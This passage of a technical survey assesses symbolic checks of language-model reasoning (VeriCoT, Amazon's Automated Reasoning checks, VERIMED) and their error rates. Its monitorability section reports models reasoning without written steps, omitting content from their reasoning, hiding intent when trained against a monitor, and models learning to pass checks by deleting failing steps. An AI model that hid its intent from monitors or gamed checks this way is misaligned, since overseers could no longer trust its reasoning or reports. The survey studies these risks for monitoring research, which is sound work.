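
The paper gives one real failure of each type. In the contradiction example, a model wrote that connexin hemichannels, which are pores in cell membranes, could deliver large therapeutic molecules. According to the source text, these pores let through molecules of up to 1,000 daltons, a unit of molecular mass. VeriCoT exposed the conflict by adding the commonsense premise that the therapeutic molecules are heavier than that, so generated premises can reveal errors as well as hide them.

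The ungrounded step came from a logic puzzle about animals. The model correctly concluded that the mouse visits the rabbit, but its reasoning included the claim that the only eating in the puzzle was the mouse eating the tiger. The puzzle also states that the rabbit eats the dog. VeriCoT didn't detect this contradiction because it takes a sentence from the source only when a step needs it for support, and no step had needed that one. The consistency test therefore checks a step only against the sentences VeriCoT has already used.

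In the untranslatable step, a model answering a tax question wrote that "there might be jurisdictional implications". VeriCoT's logic could not express possibility. When the model received this feedback, it deleted the step, and the new version passed. The answer didn't need the step, but a reader might have wanted the caveat.

### Pass rate and precision

Feng and colleagues ran VeriCoT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, on three sets of questions. ProofWriter contains artificial logic puzzles like the one about the mouse, BioASQ contains biomedical questions, and the legal set contains questions about US tax law. The pass rate is the share of traces that VeriCoT approved, and precision is the share of approved traces with a correct final answer. The last row can be calculated from the other three.

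| | ProofWriter | BioASQ | Tax law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, all traces | 75.8% | 81.4% | 80.0% |
| Pass rate | 45.2% | 25.3% | 15.2% |
| Precision | 94.1% | 84.3% | 87.0% |
| Correct answers, rejected traces | 61% | 80% | 79% |

Feng and colleagues say that passing VeriCoT's check strongly predicts a correct answer. This is true on ProofWriter, where traces that passed were right far more often than traces that failed. On BioASQ the difference was only about four percentage points, and fewer than 90 traces passed, so it could easily be due to chance. The eight-point difference on tax law could also be due to chance, since fewer than 60 traces passed.

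The figures also give the two error rates needed to judge a monitor: how often it fails to approve traces with correct answers, and how often it approves traces with wrong ones. On BioASQ, VeriCoT approved 26% of the traces with correct answers and 21% of those with wrong ones, so its approval was little help in telling correct answers from wrong ones. On ProofWriter, it approved 56% of the traces with correct answers and 11% of those with wrong ones.

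Precision here measures only whether the answer is correct. The correct answer to every ProofWriter question in this test is "true" or "false", so a model can easily reach it by bad reasoning. The answer was wrong in 5.9% of approved traces. If faulty traces reached the right answer half the time, about 12% of approved traces would be faulty.

Feng and colleagues report no comparison of VeriCoT's verdicts with human judgments of each step, which would be a direct test. *Verifying the steps of deductive reasoning chains* (2025) used a set of logical deductions whose steps people had marked as sound or unsound. Language models detected unsound steps fairly well, and better than the symbolic methods tested. The researchers nevertheless argued for transparent methods, whose verdicts others can inspect.

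### Premises that rescue bad steps

A version of VeriCoT without premise generation verified only 3.3% of the ProofWriter traces, 2.9% of the BioASQ traces and 0.6% of the legal ones. Ordinary reasoning leaves too many premises unstated for a solver to check it, so VeriCoT depends on a language model to supply them.

The language model that proposes premises is given the step they must support, so it may find a premise that supports a bad step. Suppose the reasoning being checked says, "The invoice covers a full month, so pump 2 ran all March." The conclusion doesn't follow, but it would if the supplier billed a full month only when the pump had run throughout. If the language model proposes that billing rule as common sense, the solver approves the step, even though it now depends on a dubious premise.

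This is still an improvement for an auditor who reads the premises, because the doubtful assumption is now written down. If a monitor reports only "passed", the auditor can't see that assumption. It would probably be safer to approve a trace automatically only if all its premises come from the source text, and to send the other traces to a person.

VeriCoT can also have a language model judge whether the source text supports a premise, or whether a commonsense premise is acceptable. The judge accepted between 87% and 96% of the premises attributed to the text, and between 84% and 93% of the commonsense ones. On BioASQ, it rejected about one in eight of the premises attributed to the text. Because the judge is also a language model, it may miss the same errors as the model that wrote the premises.

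VeriCoT also never looks for premises that would count against a step. If another clause of the benefits text excluded children with full-time jobs, and Charlie had such a job, VeriCoT could still use the general rule to conclude that he qualifies. Doyle's out-lists and Dung's attacks can represent such exceptions, but in VeriCoT the translator would have to write the exclusion into the rule.

### Translation errors over many steps

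If the translator gets each step right with probability 0.95, and its errors are independent, it has a 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, chance of getting all ten steps of a trace right. VeriCoT also has to translate the premises. With one premise per step there are twenty translations, and the chance of getting them all right falls to about 36%. To get all ten steps right 90% of the time, the translator would need to be about 99% accurate on each step.

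The errors are probably not independent, because later steps reuse symbols that earlier steps introduced. Completely correct traces may therefore be more common than these figures suggest, but one badly chosen symbol can affect several steps. The missing year in the benefits example would affect every later statement about who qualifies. Translating the same text several times and comparing the results, as Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks do, can catch such errors, although an ambiguous sentence may have several correct translations.

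Many translation errors probably cause false alarms, because a wrong formula often won't follow from the established statements. This may partly explain why VeriCoT rejected 44% of the ProofWriter traces with correct answers and 83% of the legal ones. "Ungrounded" was the most common error label, but it doesn't show whether the model's reasoning or the translation was at fault.

In *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested VeriCoT against their own method on 200 problems from each of several datasets. This table shows the accuracy of VeriCoT and of ordinary step-by-step prompting on two of those datasets.

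| Model | ProofWriter, prompting | ProofWriter, VeriCoT | FOLIO, prompting | FOLIO, VeriCoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.1% | 73.4% | 64.5% | 66.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.5% | 80.1% | 68.0% | 64.4% |
| GPT-4o | 74.0% | 80.6% | 70.5% | 66.2% |

FOLIO has longer and more complex sentences than ProofWriter, and its problems often rely on unstated common sense. VeriCoT helped all three models on ProofWriter but made the two stronger models less accurate on FOLIO. Weakness in translation could explain this difference, but the comparison didn't isolate that cause.

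### Self-correction

When a trace fails, VeriCoT can show the model which steps failed and why, and prompt it to revise its reasoning. This table gives the results before and after one round of revision, without the judge. The last row is again calculated from the published figures.

| | ProofWriter | BioASQ | Tax law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 45.2% → 60.1% | 25.3% → 33.4% | 15.2% → 25.2% |
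| Precision | 94.1% → 90.1% | 84.3% → 86.3% | 87.0% → 85.5% |
| Correct answers, all traces | 75.8% → 74.1% | 81.4% → 82.0% | 80.0% → 81.4% |
| Correct answers, newly approved traces | 78% | 93% | 84% |

The pass rate rose by 8 to 15 points, but the share of correct answers hardly changed. Most of the revisions therefore produced new reasoning for the same answers. This is useful if the new reasoning is better, but a model can also make a trace pass by deleting whatever failed the solver's check, as it did with the legal caveat.

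On ProofWriter, the traces that passed only after revision were right much less often than the 94.1% that had passed at the first attempt. BioASQ showed no such drop, but fewer than 30 of its traces passed after revision. An audit record should keep the first version of a trace and its errors, since a pass after revision may be weaker evidence.

### Whether the written steps are the model's reasons

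VeriCoT tests only whether the written steps support the conclusion. Even a perfect translation of a sound argument doesn't show that the model reached its answer that way. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes why a model gave an answer from which steps it took, and VeriCoT's test establishes neither.

As with an ArgLLM, this may be enough to monitor factual claims, but it isn't enough to detect hidden motives. A model that recommends a supplier for an undisclosed reason could still write a valid argument based on the supplier's prices and delivery times.

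The gap between models' written and actual reasoning seems to be growing. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

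One test measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing down any working. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models could only solve problems that would take the student up to about 6 minutes. The benefits question is far easier, so a current model could probably answer it first and write the four steps afterwards.

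AISI also found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they have difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words. The finding covers only models given explicit instructions, and AISI gave no figures on how often models omit content in ordinary use. VeriCoT could not detect such an omission, since it checks only the written steps.

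In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found that models that are better at predicting text before any further training are also better at reasoning without written steps. Some changes in architecture also improve this ability. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs, can give it more control over what it writes in its reasoning. The researchers call both abilities imperfect measures of how hard a model is to monitor, but they expect monitoring through written reasoning to become harder as models improve. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, from December 2025, had reported more optimistic results. It found no meaningful harm to monitorability from reinforcement learning at the scale used then, and found that reading a model's reasoning was much more effective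 than reading only its actions and answers.

Some checks try to connect the text with the model's behavior. *NSF-CoT* (Pramanik, Maliha and colleagues, 2026) combines a solver and a language-model judge with tests that estimate which facts the model relied on when it wrote each step. It gives each step two scores, one for whether the whole source text supports it and one for whether those facts do. A step supported only by the whole text may be a justification the model added afterwards. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026) looks for signs of faulty reasoning in the model's internal computation instead of its text, and uses them to correct some errors. Neither method's evidence is as easy to recheck as a stored formula.

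### The check as a training reward

Feng and colleagues also used VeriCoT to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small model. They first trained it on about 1,200 traces written by Claude. The model's accuracy on BioASQ was 79.7% when it was trained on traces that had passed VeriCoT and 78.5% when it was trained on randomly chosen ones. On ProofWriter, the figures were 51.1% and 47.3%. VeriCoT can therefore help select training data when nobody knows the right answers.

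VeriCoT then trained the model to prefer reasoning traces that passed the check over ones that failed, using about 900 pairs. The model's pass rate rose from 22.9% to 26.8% on BioASQ and from 23.2% to 27.8% on ProofWriter, while accuracy changed by less than a percentage point. As with self-correction, the model became better at passing the check without giving noticeably better answers.

The conference version of the paper adds a short reinforcement learning experiment. Feng and colleagues compared a reward for correct answers with one that also counted VeriCoT's verdict. Including the verdict raised the pass rate by about two points and accuracy by about one, but lowered precision by about two, so a pass became slightly weaker evidence of a correct answer. The training lasted only four steps, so these differences may mean nothing, but a lasting drop in precision would make the check less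 useful as a monitor.

Ali, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Novel Deductions*, trained models with a solver's verdicts for much longer. Their system, SPRING, has a model translate a logic puzzle's clues into formulas and write each reasoning step in both English and logic. The solver then checks the steps. Because a model could collect rewards by repeating earlier conclusions, SPRING rewards a deduction only if it follows from the clues but not from the earlier steps alone. It also penalizes contradictions and rewards correct answers.

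With this method, Qwen3-8B solved 77.9% of a set of logic-grid puzzles, compared with 70.9% for the best version trained only on correct answers. On puzzles about truth-tellers and liars, the figures were 93.1% and 77.1%.

An analysis of another model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, is more relevant to monitoring. It compares three versions of the reward on the logic-grid puzzles by the share of readable formal steps that the solver found valid.

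| Reward | Puzzles solved | Valid steps, solved puzzles | Valid steps, failed puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the reward for new deductions | 61.4% | 98% | 82% |
| Also without the penalty for contradictions | 66.1% | 95% | 91% |
| Full version | 73.7% | 99% | 99% |

With the full reward, steps in failed puzzles were valid as often as steps in solved ones. The model had improved, but a monitor that relied on step validity could no longer identify its wrong answers and would have worked better on the weakest model in the table.

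The solver tests the steps against the model's own translation of the clues, so a mistranslated clue can lead to valid steps toward a wrong answer. The model may also have stopped too early, since its failed traces averaged 9 steps and its solved ones averaged 22. The reward requires the steps to be consistent with the final answer but not to entail it, so a model can write a few valid steps and then guess. A monitor that required entailment, as VeriCoT does, would catch such a guess but not a mistranslated clue.

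Earlier experiments at OpenAI, reported in *CoT Monitoring* (2025), rewarded a model for satisfying a monitor that read its reasoning. This helped at first, but with too much of this training, the model kept exploiting flaws in its tasks while its written reasoning hid its intent. The monitor was a language model looking for bad intent, and nobody seems to have run the same test with a solver. A solver would be harder to fool with clever wording, but it would also accept an innocent proof that had nothing to do with the model's plans.

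*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a way to improve written reasoning without training against a monitor. The method rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its own output, which requires neither a monitor nor correct answers. This made reasoning easier to monitor in three models that the researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor, and it helped monitors predict unsafe responses from ordinary models. A developer could combine this training with a solver check left out of the reward, so that the model never learns to satisfy the check.

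## Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks, a deployed service (2025)

Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks compare a chatbot's answers with a fixed set of formal rules. A language model translates a written policy, such as an airline's refund terms, into these rules in advance, and experts can correct them before the service uses them. VeriCoT collects new premises for every piece of reasoning, so a reader has to judge them each time.

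Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, announced a preview of the service in December 2024, in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)*, and made it generally available in August 2025. In November 2025, Sam Bayless and others who built the service posted the first version of what became An and colleagues' paper.

### From a written policy to rules

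The service splits the policy into passages. For each passage, a language model writes variables with English descriptions and rules that connect the variables. The paper's running example is a park's admission policy. One of its variables is isLowSeason, described as "Whether the admission day is in the low season", and one rule sets the admission fee in the low season to 75% of the base fee. The service then merges variables from different passages that seem to mean the same thing. It produced 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules from a 274-page document.

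An and colleagues give experts several ways to vet the resulting rules. A program checks for unused variables and contradictory rules. Experts can read the rules in English generated from fixed templates, so no language model can distort them. They can also write test questions with known verdicts, or have a solver generate test cases from the rules. A "fidelity report", which AWS describes in *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, links each rule to the sentences that support it and scores how accurately the rules represent the document.

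The experts have to check the direction of each rule carefully. One of AWS's sample rules makes employees eligible for parental leave if they work full-time and have more than 12 months of service. The rule doesn't cover anyone else, so if a chatbot told a full-time employee with three months of service that they were eligible, this rule alone would not contradict the answer. The policy would also need a rule that employees with shorter service are not eligible. Yet An and colleagues use almost the same case as an example of an answer that contradicts the policy in their instructions to the language-model judges they tested. Human readers assume that a rule giving leave to employees with a year of service excludes everyone else, but a literal translation of the rule omits that assumption.

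### The verdicts and their evidence

When the chatbot answers a question, language models translate the exchange into premises and claims. If a full-time employee with 18 months of service asks whether they qualify for parental leave and the chatbot says yes, the premises are "full-time" and "18 months", and the claim is "eligible". A solver then checks the claim against the policy.

| Verdict | When the service returns it | Evidence |
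|---|---|---|
| Valid | The rules and premises entail the claim. | the rules that prove it, and a situation in which the claim is true |
| Invalid | The rules and premises entail that the claim is false. | the rules that the claim violates |
| Satisfiable | They entail neither. | one situation in which the claim is true and one in which it is false |
| Impossible | The premises contradict the rules, or the rules contradict each other. | the conflicting rules |
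| Translation ambiguous | The translations disagree. | up to two competing translations, and situations that show how they differ |
| No translations | The policy has no variables for some or all of the text. | none, though other findings list the untranslated parts |
| Too complex | The text exceeds the service's limits. | none |

Like VeriCoT, the service tests for contradictions before it tests whether a claim is valid. It returns its verdict to the customer's application without blocking the answer, and the application then shows the answer, revises it or asks the user for more information.

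### The park example

A senior with a budget of $35.40 wants to visit the park in the low season, and the chatbot answers that this is not enough. Seniors get a 40% discount, and any discount carries a $10 processing fee. Visitors can buy credits in groups of five, at $0.60 each, and each credit pays $1 of the fee. Credits can cover up to half the fee, but using them caps the discount at 25%.

| | Without credits | With 15 credits |
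|---|---|---|
| Low-season fee | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| After the discount | $22.50 | $28.125 |
| With the processing fee | $32.50 | $38.125 |
| What the visitor spends before tax | $32.50 | $23.125 in cash and $9 on credits |
| With 10% tax | $35.75 | $35.3375 |

The visitor can get in by buying 15 credits, so "not enough" doesn't follow from the policy. The service returns "satisfiable" and shows one situation with credits and one without. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, two older models, judged the chatbot's answer valid. They worked out the price without credits correctly, then assumed that the smaller discount would make credits more expensive.

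The result "satisfiable" is arguably too mild. Someone who asks whether $35.40 is enough wants to know whether any way of paying works. One does, so "no" is wrong. But the service's rules cannot express "there is a way to pay", so it treats the number of credits as a missing fact about the visitor. An and colleagues left out such statements because policies written for people rarely need complex ones.

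The verdict also depends on how the policy model encodes the sentence "A federal tax of 10% applies to the final expense." The model applies the tax to what the visitor spends. If the tax applied to the full fee of $38.125 instead, the visit with credits would cost $35.94, and the chatbot's answer would be valid. The solver can't determine which reading the park intended, so a person has to decide.

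### Redundant translation

To catch mistakes in translating the chatbot's answers, the service has several language models translate the same text. The experiments used three. A solver compares the translations by meaning, so two formulas that look different can still agree. A translation's confidence score is the share of the models' translations that support it. If two models translated the park answer as "entry is not allowed" and the third as "entry is allowed", the scores would be 2/3 and 1/3. By default all three must agree, so the service would return "translation ambiguous".

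A clear sentence can also receive this verdict. An and colleagues found that the models also disagree when a policy has overlapping variables, and AWS says that vague variable descriptions have the same effect. For example, if a variable is described only as "How long the employee has worked", the models have no instruction to convert two years into 24 months.

Agreement can also be wrong, since three models may make the same mistake. AWS warns customers that translation errors can produce incorrect "valid" verdicts. Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, measured how well voting detects bad translations that a solver's result doesn't reveal. For example, a translator might write "less than" for "greater than", and the solver could still find the formulas satisfiable. Of the 950 translations in their test, 260 were wrong in this way. A vote among five translations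 scored a correct translation above a wrong one about 86% of the time, where chance would be 50%. A language model trained to spot such errors reached 96%. Several of the researchers work at AWS, but they tested voting in general, not the service. The trained model's score would be a useful extra warning, though an auditor could not recheck it like a solver's result.

Redundancy also guards only against errors in translating answers. All three models use the same policy rules, so they could all agree on the park answer even if the tax rule were wrong.

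### Results on ConditionalQA-logic

The main test uses questions about policy documents, with answers that hold only under certain conditions. An and colleagues kept the correct answers and made bad ones by removing conditions, reversing answers or merging contradictory answers. The resulting dataset, ConditionalQA-logic, has 377 valid answers and 186 that the service should not approve. The service generated the policy rules automatically, and no expert vetted them.

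Soundness is again based on the share of all decisions that are wrong approvals, whereas the false-positive rate is the share of bad answers that a method approves. Precision is the share of its approvals that are correct, and recall is the share of valid answers that it approves.

| Method | Soundness | False-positive rate | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon service, three of three translations agree | 99.4% | 1.8% | 94.4% | 14.9% |
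| Amazon service, two of three agree | 99.2% | 2.5% | 93.2% | 16.9% |
| Amazon service, one translation | 98.4% | 4.8% | 92.2% | 28.0% |
| Language-model judge, three of three calls agree | 98.2% | 5.4% | 92.4% | 32.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | 97.9% | 6.3% | 92.0% | 35.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking | 97.1% | 8.8% | 92.7% | 55.0% |
| LINC, an earlier system with a theorem prover | 99.9% | 0.2% | 98.7% | 6.6% |

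With a single translation, the service does about as well as three judge calls that must agree. Redundancy sets it apart, but requiring three matching translations prevented 148 of the 317 correct approvals as well as 17 of the 27 wrong ones.

Any method can raise its soundness by approving fewer answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking made 622 correct approvals and 49 wrong ones. Randomly discarding four out of five would leave about 124 correct approvals and 10 wrong ones. Soundness would rise to 99.4%, the same as the Amazon service's, and recall would be 11%. The service's recall is slightly higher, at 14.9%. The comparison is imprecise because An and colleagues tested each answer three times, so the service's ten wrong approvals may come from as few as four different answers.

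The case for using the service instead of a judge therefore depends less on its accuracy than on its evidence, which other people can recheck. AWS nonetheless advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses from LLMs" in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025). In An and colleagues' test, the service detected 14.9% of the correct responses, and 42.4% of all its decisions were right, compared with 33% if it had rejected every answer. A later AWS post, *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock*, limits the 99% figure to unambiguous translations.

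An and colleagues acknowledge that their artificial errors may not resemble the ones chatbots make. They also report that numerical tables, cross-references and unstated assumptions are hard to formalize without an expert, and that unclear pronouns or time limits can lead to incorrect formulas. Each check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average.

### What experts changed in an airline's policy

In a smaller study, An and colleagues compared automatically generated rules for Ryanair's refund policy with a version that a person revised over several hours. On 62 test cases, the revision raised recall from 25.0% to 45.5% and reduced wrong approvals from two to none. Only 18 of the cases were bad answers, so having no wrong approvals would still be compatible with an actual false-positive rate as high as 15%. The reviser could also use about two-thirds of the tests while working.

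The study gives examples of what the experts have to settle. Ryanair's policy allows passengers a refund if their flight is delayed by at least five hours, but it doesn't specify whether this includes passengers who took the flight anyway. It also doesn't specify what happens if a death occurs on the day of travel rather than before it.

Other problems came from exceptions. The policy first denies refunds to anyone who missed a flight that operated, but later allows them in special cases, such as when the airline refused to board the passenger. The translator wrote both as rules without exceptions. When a chatbot correctly told such a passenger that a refund was due, the service returned "impossible" and listed the two conflicting rules. In Doyle's system, the special cases could go in the general rule's out-list, but here an expert has to write them into the rule itself. The expert can see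 which rules to fix because the verdict lists them.

### Revising answers with the service's feedback

An application can pass the service's evidence back to the language model and have the model revise its answer. On vetted policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of valid answers from 9% to 46%. Within five rounds, revision made valid 83% of the answers that started as "invalid" and 69% of the "satisfiable" ones, for which the two situations show which condition is missing. It made valid only 25% of the ambiguous answers and none of the "impossible" ones, because those usually require a change to the policy.

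The service itself decided which revised answers were valid, so these figures don't show that the answers had become correct. Another experiment on ConditionalQA-logic tested how easily revised answers could pass different checks. It included 14 questions with no answer in the documents.

| Check that guided the revisions | Approved at first | Approved after up to ten rounds | Unanswerable questions with an approved answer |
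|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon service | 10.5% | 23.6% | 1 of 14 |
| Language-model judge, three calls | 23.8% | 77.6% | 9 of 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 as judge | 42.0% | 99.8% | 14 of 14 |

This is better evidence for the service than the main test is. With enough attempts, a model could get a single judge to accept almost any answer, while the solver still rejected most of them. Some of that difference is due to the service's low recall, and 14 questions is a very small sample. But a monitor is likely to have to check many revised answers, so a check that fails after one or two attempts would be of little use.

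The three-call judge rejected about 43% of the answers that the service finally approved. This is weak evidence that the approvals were wrong, because in the main test the same kind of judge also rejected two thirds of the valid answers.

### What an outside party can recheck

In *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application*, AWS recommends that customers log the question and answer, the translated premises and claims, the verdict with its rules, any revisions, what the application did, and the versions in use. Customers can save immutable, numbered versions of a policy. With the log and the matching policy version, an auditor could confirm a "valid" verdict using a different solver, which would also help protect against the kind of solver defects that Philipp found.

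The auditor can also compare the translation with the original text, using the variable descriptions as a glossary. AWS's sample log entry shows why this is necessary. A user asks "Am I eligible for parental leave?" and the chatbot says yes. The recorded premises are that the user works full-time and has 24 months of service, but neither the question nor the answer mentions these facts. Whoever wrote the sample probably shortened the question, but in a real log the same entry would mean that the approval depended on facts nobody had stated.

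The sample also omits the policy version, the confidence score and any untranslated text. Untranslated text matters because a "valid" verdict covers only what the policy has variables for. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who writes, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". If no variable records whether a note is fake, the service might call this valid. The service should also list "fake doctor's note" as untranslated, but AWS's sample code for combining several findings ranks "no translations" as better than "valid", so an application that stored only the overall verdict would record "valid" and lose the warning.

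Some answers may never reach the solver. If a developer forgets to mark the text for checking, two of the three ways of calling the service skip the check without an error message. Only a usage count of zero in the response shows that the check was skipped, so an auditor would want that count in the log too.

Even with a complete log, the policy rules depend on the judgment of the expert who approved them. The fidelity report would link the park's tax rule to the sentence about tax under either reading of "expense", so the link can't show which reading is right. Recording who approved each rule and how they resolved any ambiguity would help. AWS says that automated reasoning is unsuitable for subjective decisions that need human judgment, and choosing between two readings of a policy is often such a decision.

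### Outside assessments in 2026

Nobody outside Amazon seems to have published a measurement of the service's accuracy. An and colleagues ran all the tests above. They have not released ConditionalQA-logic, so other researchers can't repeat the main experiment, but those researchers could test the public service on their own data.

Livshits (2026) discusses the paper in *LLMs + Security = Trouble* but does not test the service. Writing about code checking, Livshits argues that people become the least reliable part of the process when a tool leaves them many cases to settle, because developers tend to accept every change. The same could happen with chatbots. At a recall of 14.9%, about 85 of every 100 correct answers would need revision or review, and reviewers who mostly see correct answers may start approving them out of habit.

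Mazza and Levi (2026), in *SCOPE*, argue that solver encodings like Amazon's cannot express parts of many real policies, such as counting how often something happens in a conversation. For example, if a chatbot must transfer a customer after three complaints, another program would have to count the complaints first. Their alternative combines narrow questions for small language models with ordinary code. It can express more, but they acknowledge that it gives up formal guarantees, and they did not compare it with Amazon's service.

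The only reports from users come through AWS. Customers told the company that repeatedly adjusting a policy was the hardest part of developing one. In June 2026, AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) introduced two tools. One proposes changes to a policy until it passes the customer's tests, and the other rewrites variable descriptions to make "translation ambiguous" verdicts less common.

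A person has to approve each change, and should be especially careful with the rewritten descriptions. A new description can make all three translators agree on one reading of a phrase before anyone has decided whether it is right. The confidence score would then rise to 3/3 and the warning would disappear, even if the policy's owner meant something else.

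## What ambiguity does to a symbolic check, seen in an audit of dialysis requirements (2026)

Amazon's service issues a warning when its translators produce conflicting versions of a chatbot's answer. VERIMED, a tool for auditing written software requirements, treats such a conflict as a sign that the requirement is ambiguous and rewrites it. In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, Hall and Eiers (2026) tested it on 64 safety requirements for a hemodialysis machine, which filters a patient's blood.

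### How VERIMED finds an ambiguous requirement

A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, translates each requirement five times, using a fixed list of 85 variables. The solver z3 then compares every pair of formulas. For formulas a and b and background facts K, such as "flow rates are never negative", it tests two combinations:

- K, a and not b
- K, b and not a

If neither combination can be true, the formulas are equivalent. Otherwise the solver returns a machine state that one formula allows and the other forbids. VERIMED flags the requirement, and the language model uses this state to rewrite the sentence more precisely. The process repeats until all five translations agree, and a user can then review the new wording.

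Hall and Eiers illustrate the method with three translations of one requirement, that the temperature of the dialysis fluid "must be within 33 to 40°C".

| Formula | 33°C | 36°C | 40°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 < t < 40 | forbidden | allowed | forbidden |
| 33 ≤ t ≤ 40 | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| 33 < t ≤ 40 | forbidden | allowed | allowed |

The solver finds that the formulas disagree only at 33°C and 40°C. The rewritten requirement adds the word "inclusive", which leaves only the second formula.

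### What the audit found

VERIMED flagged 12 of the 64 requirements, and after these were rewritten, the translations of all 12 agreed. Several problems concerned boundaries. For example, one requirement sets an air detection limit of 0.2 mL for flows of "0 to 200 mL/min", and the next sets a limit of 0.3 mL for "200 to 400 mL/min". If both ranges include 200, the limit at that flow has to be both 0.2 mL and 0.3 mL.

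A consistency check on the whole document would miss this, because the formulas would rule out only a flow of exactly 200, and the machine can satisfy both requirements at any other flow. The rewritten version assigns 200 to the lower range, which has the stricter limit.

Hall and Eiers also planted faults in the requirements, such as a changed threshold. VERIMED detected 249 of 256 by comparing each altered requirement's formula with the original's. This shows that a change in meaning usually changes the formula, but the comparison needs a correct original, which an auditor of a real document doesn't have.

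In a separate test with 64 altered requirements, the consistency check caught none of the faults because every altered document was still consistent. One alteration even reversed what the machine should do when the fluid is too cold. Comparison with the originals caught 63 of the 64 faults.

### When agreement is misleading

As with Amazon's service, the translations can agree on a wrong reading, and VERIMED then reports no ambiguity. This may have happened with the requirement that the fluid's conductivity "must be within 12.5 to 16.0 mS/cm". Another requires the machine to bypass the dialyzer, the filter that cleans the blood, when the conductivity goes outside its limits. VERIMED treated the first requirement as always true, which meant the conductivity could never go outside its limits, so it marked the second as redundant.

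But "must" here probably expresses a goal, and the bypass protects the patient when the machine fails to meet it. VERIMED did not flag the conductivity requirement as ambiguous. Hall and Eiers advise engineers to treat redundancy as a reason for review. This is sensible because deleting the "redundant" requirement could remove a safety measure.

Rewriting creates a different risk, because a sentence can become unambiguous by changing its meaning. Three of the published rewrites seem to do this.

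| Subject | Original wording | Rewritten wording | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anticoagulant pump | "at the set rate or set volume" | "at exactly the set rate" | drops the option of a set volume |
| Blood pump, after an empty dialyzer is confirmed | "cannot be started anymore" | "cannot be started or kept running anymore" | also requires a running pump to stop |
| Blood pump, after 400 mL | "stops automatically" | "stops automatically and remains stopped" | also forbids a restart |

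The manufacturer may have intended some of these additions, but the agreement among the new translations is not evidence that it did. Hall and Eiers acknowledge that they do not directly measure whether the formulas match what the requirements' writers intended. They also report 14 different translations of the anticoagulant requirement, although five samples can give at most five, and they don't explain the discrepancy.

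An audit record should therefore also keep the competing formulas and the case that separates them.

### Kinds of ambiguity and their effects

A wrong reading can damage the record by merging two claims, splitting one claim into two, creating a false conflict or hiding a real one. The table gives an example for each common kind of ambiguity. Four of its sentences are adapted from AmbiEnt, a collection of 1,645 sentence pairs that Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity*.

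| Kind | Sentence | Possible readings | What a wrong reading can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word sense | John and Anna are married. | to each other, or each to someone | Merge: a record of two separate marriages seems to support "John and Anna are a couple." |
| Quantifier scope | The novel has not been banned in many schools. | Many schools allow it, or not many have banned it. | Invent a conflict with "Many schools have banned the novel." |
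| Reference | The standby pump ran all March. | Pump 2, or some other pump | Split: one claim about pump 2 gets two entries, and retracting one leaves the other. |
| Vagueness | Half of Americans favor gun control. | exactly half, or about half | Invent a conflict with "Nearly half of Americans favor gun control." |
| Unstated time | Pump 2 is off. | on 9 March, or on 20 March | Merge: two reports become one claim, so correcting one withdraws both. |
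| Generic with exceptions | Pumps restart by themselves after a power cut. | every pump, or pumps normally | Invent a conflict with "Pump 2 needs a manual restart." |
| Hedge | I'm afraid the cat was hit by a car. | a worry, or bad news | Hide a conflict with "The cat was not hit by a car." |
| Implied meaning | Pump 2 ran until 9 March. | It then stopped, or it may have continued. | Hide a conflict with "Pump 2 ran on 12 March." |

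Most of these kinds can also have other effects. If the speaker meant that not many schools have banned the novel, the opposite mistake hides a conflict instead of inventing one. For a monitor, an invented conflict mostly wastes a reviewer's time. The other three errors are more dangerous because they can let a bad claim be approved without review.

### The pump example with a second reading

In the pump example, claim C is "Pump 2 ran all March" and claim D is "Pump 2 drew no power on 9 March". They conflict if "ran all March" means the pump never stopped. But an operator might write the same words about a pump that was in service all month with a few stoppages. The engine's results depend on which reading the translator chooses.

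| | The pump never stopped | The pump was in service, with possible stoppages |
|---|---|---|
| C and D | conflict | compatible |
| Nogood | {A, B} | none |
| Grounded extension | {e2} | {a, b, e1, e2} |
| De Kleer's label for H, the average power | empty | {A, B} |

Under the second interpretation, the log and the meter can both be accurate, and the monitor accepts every argument. The engine's results are correct in both columns, so rechecking them would not help an auditor choose between the two interpretations.

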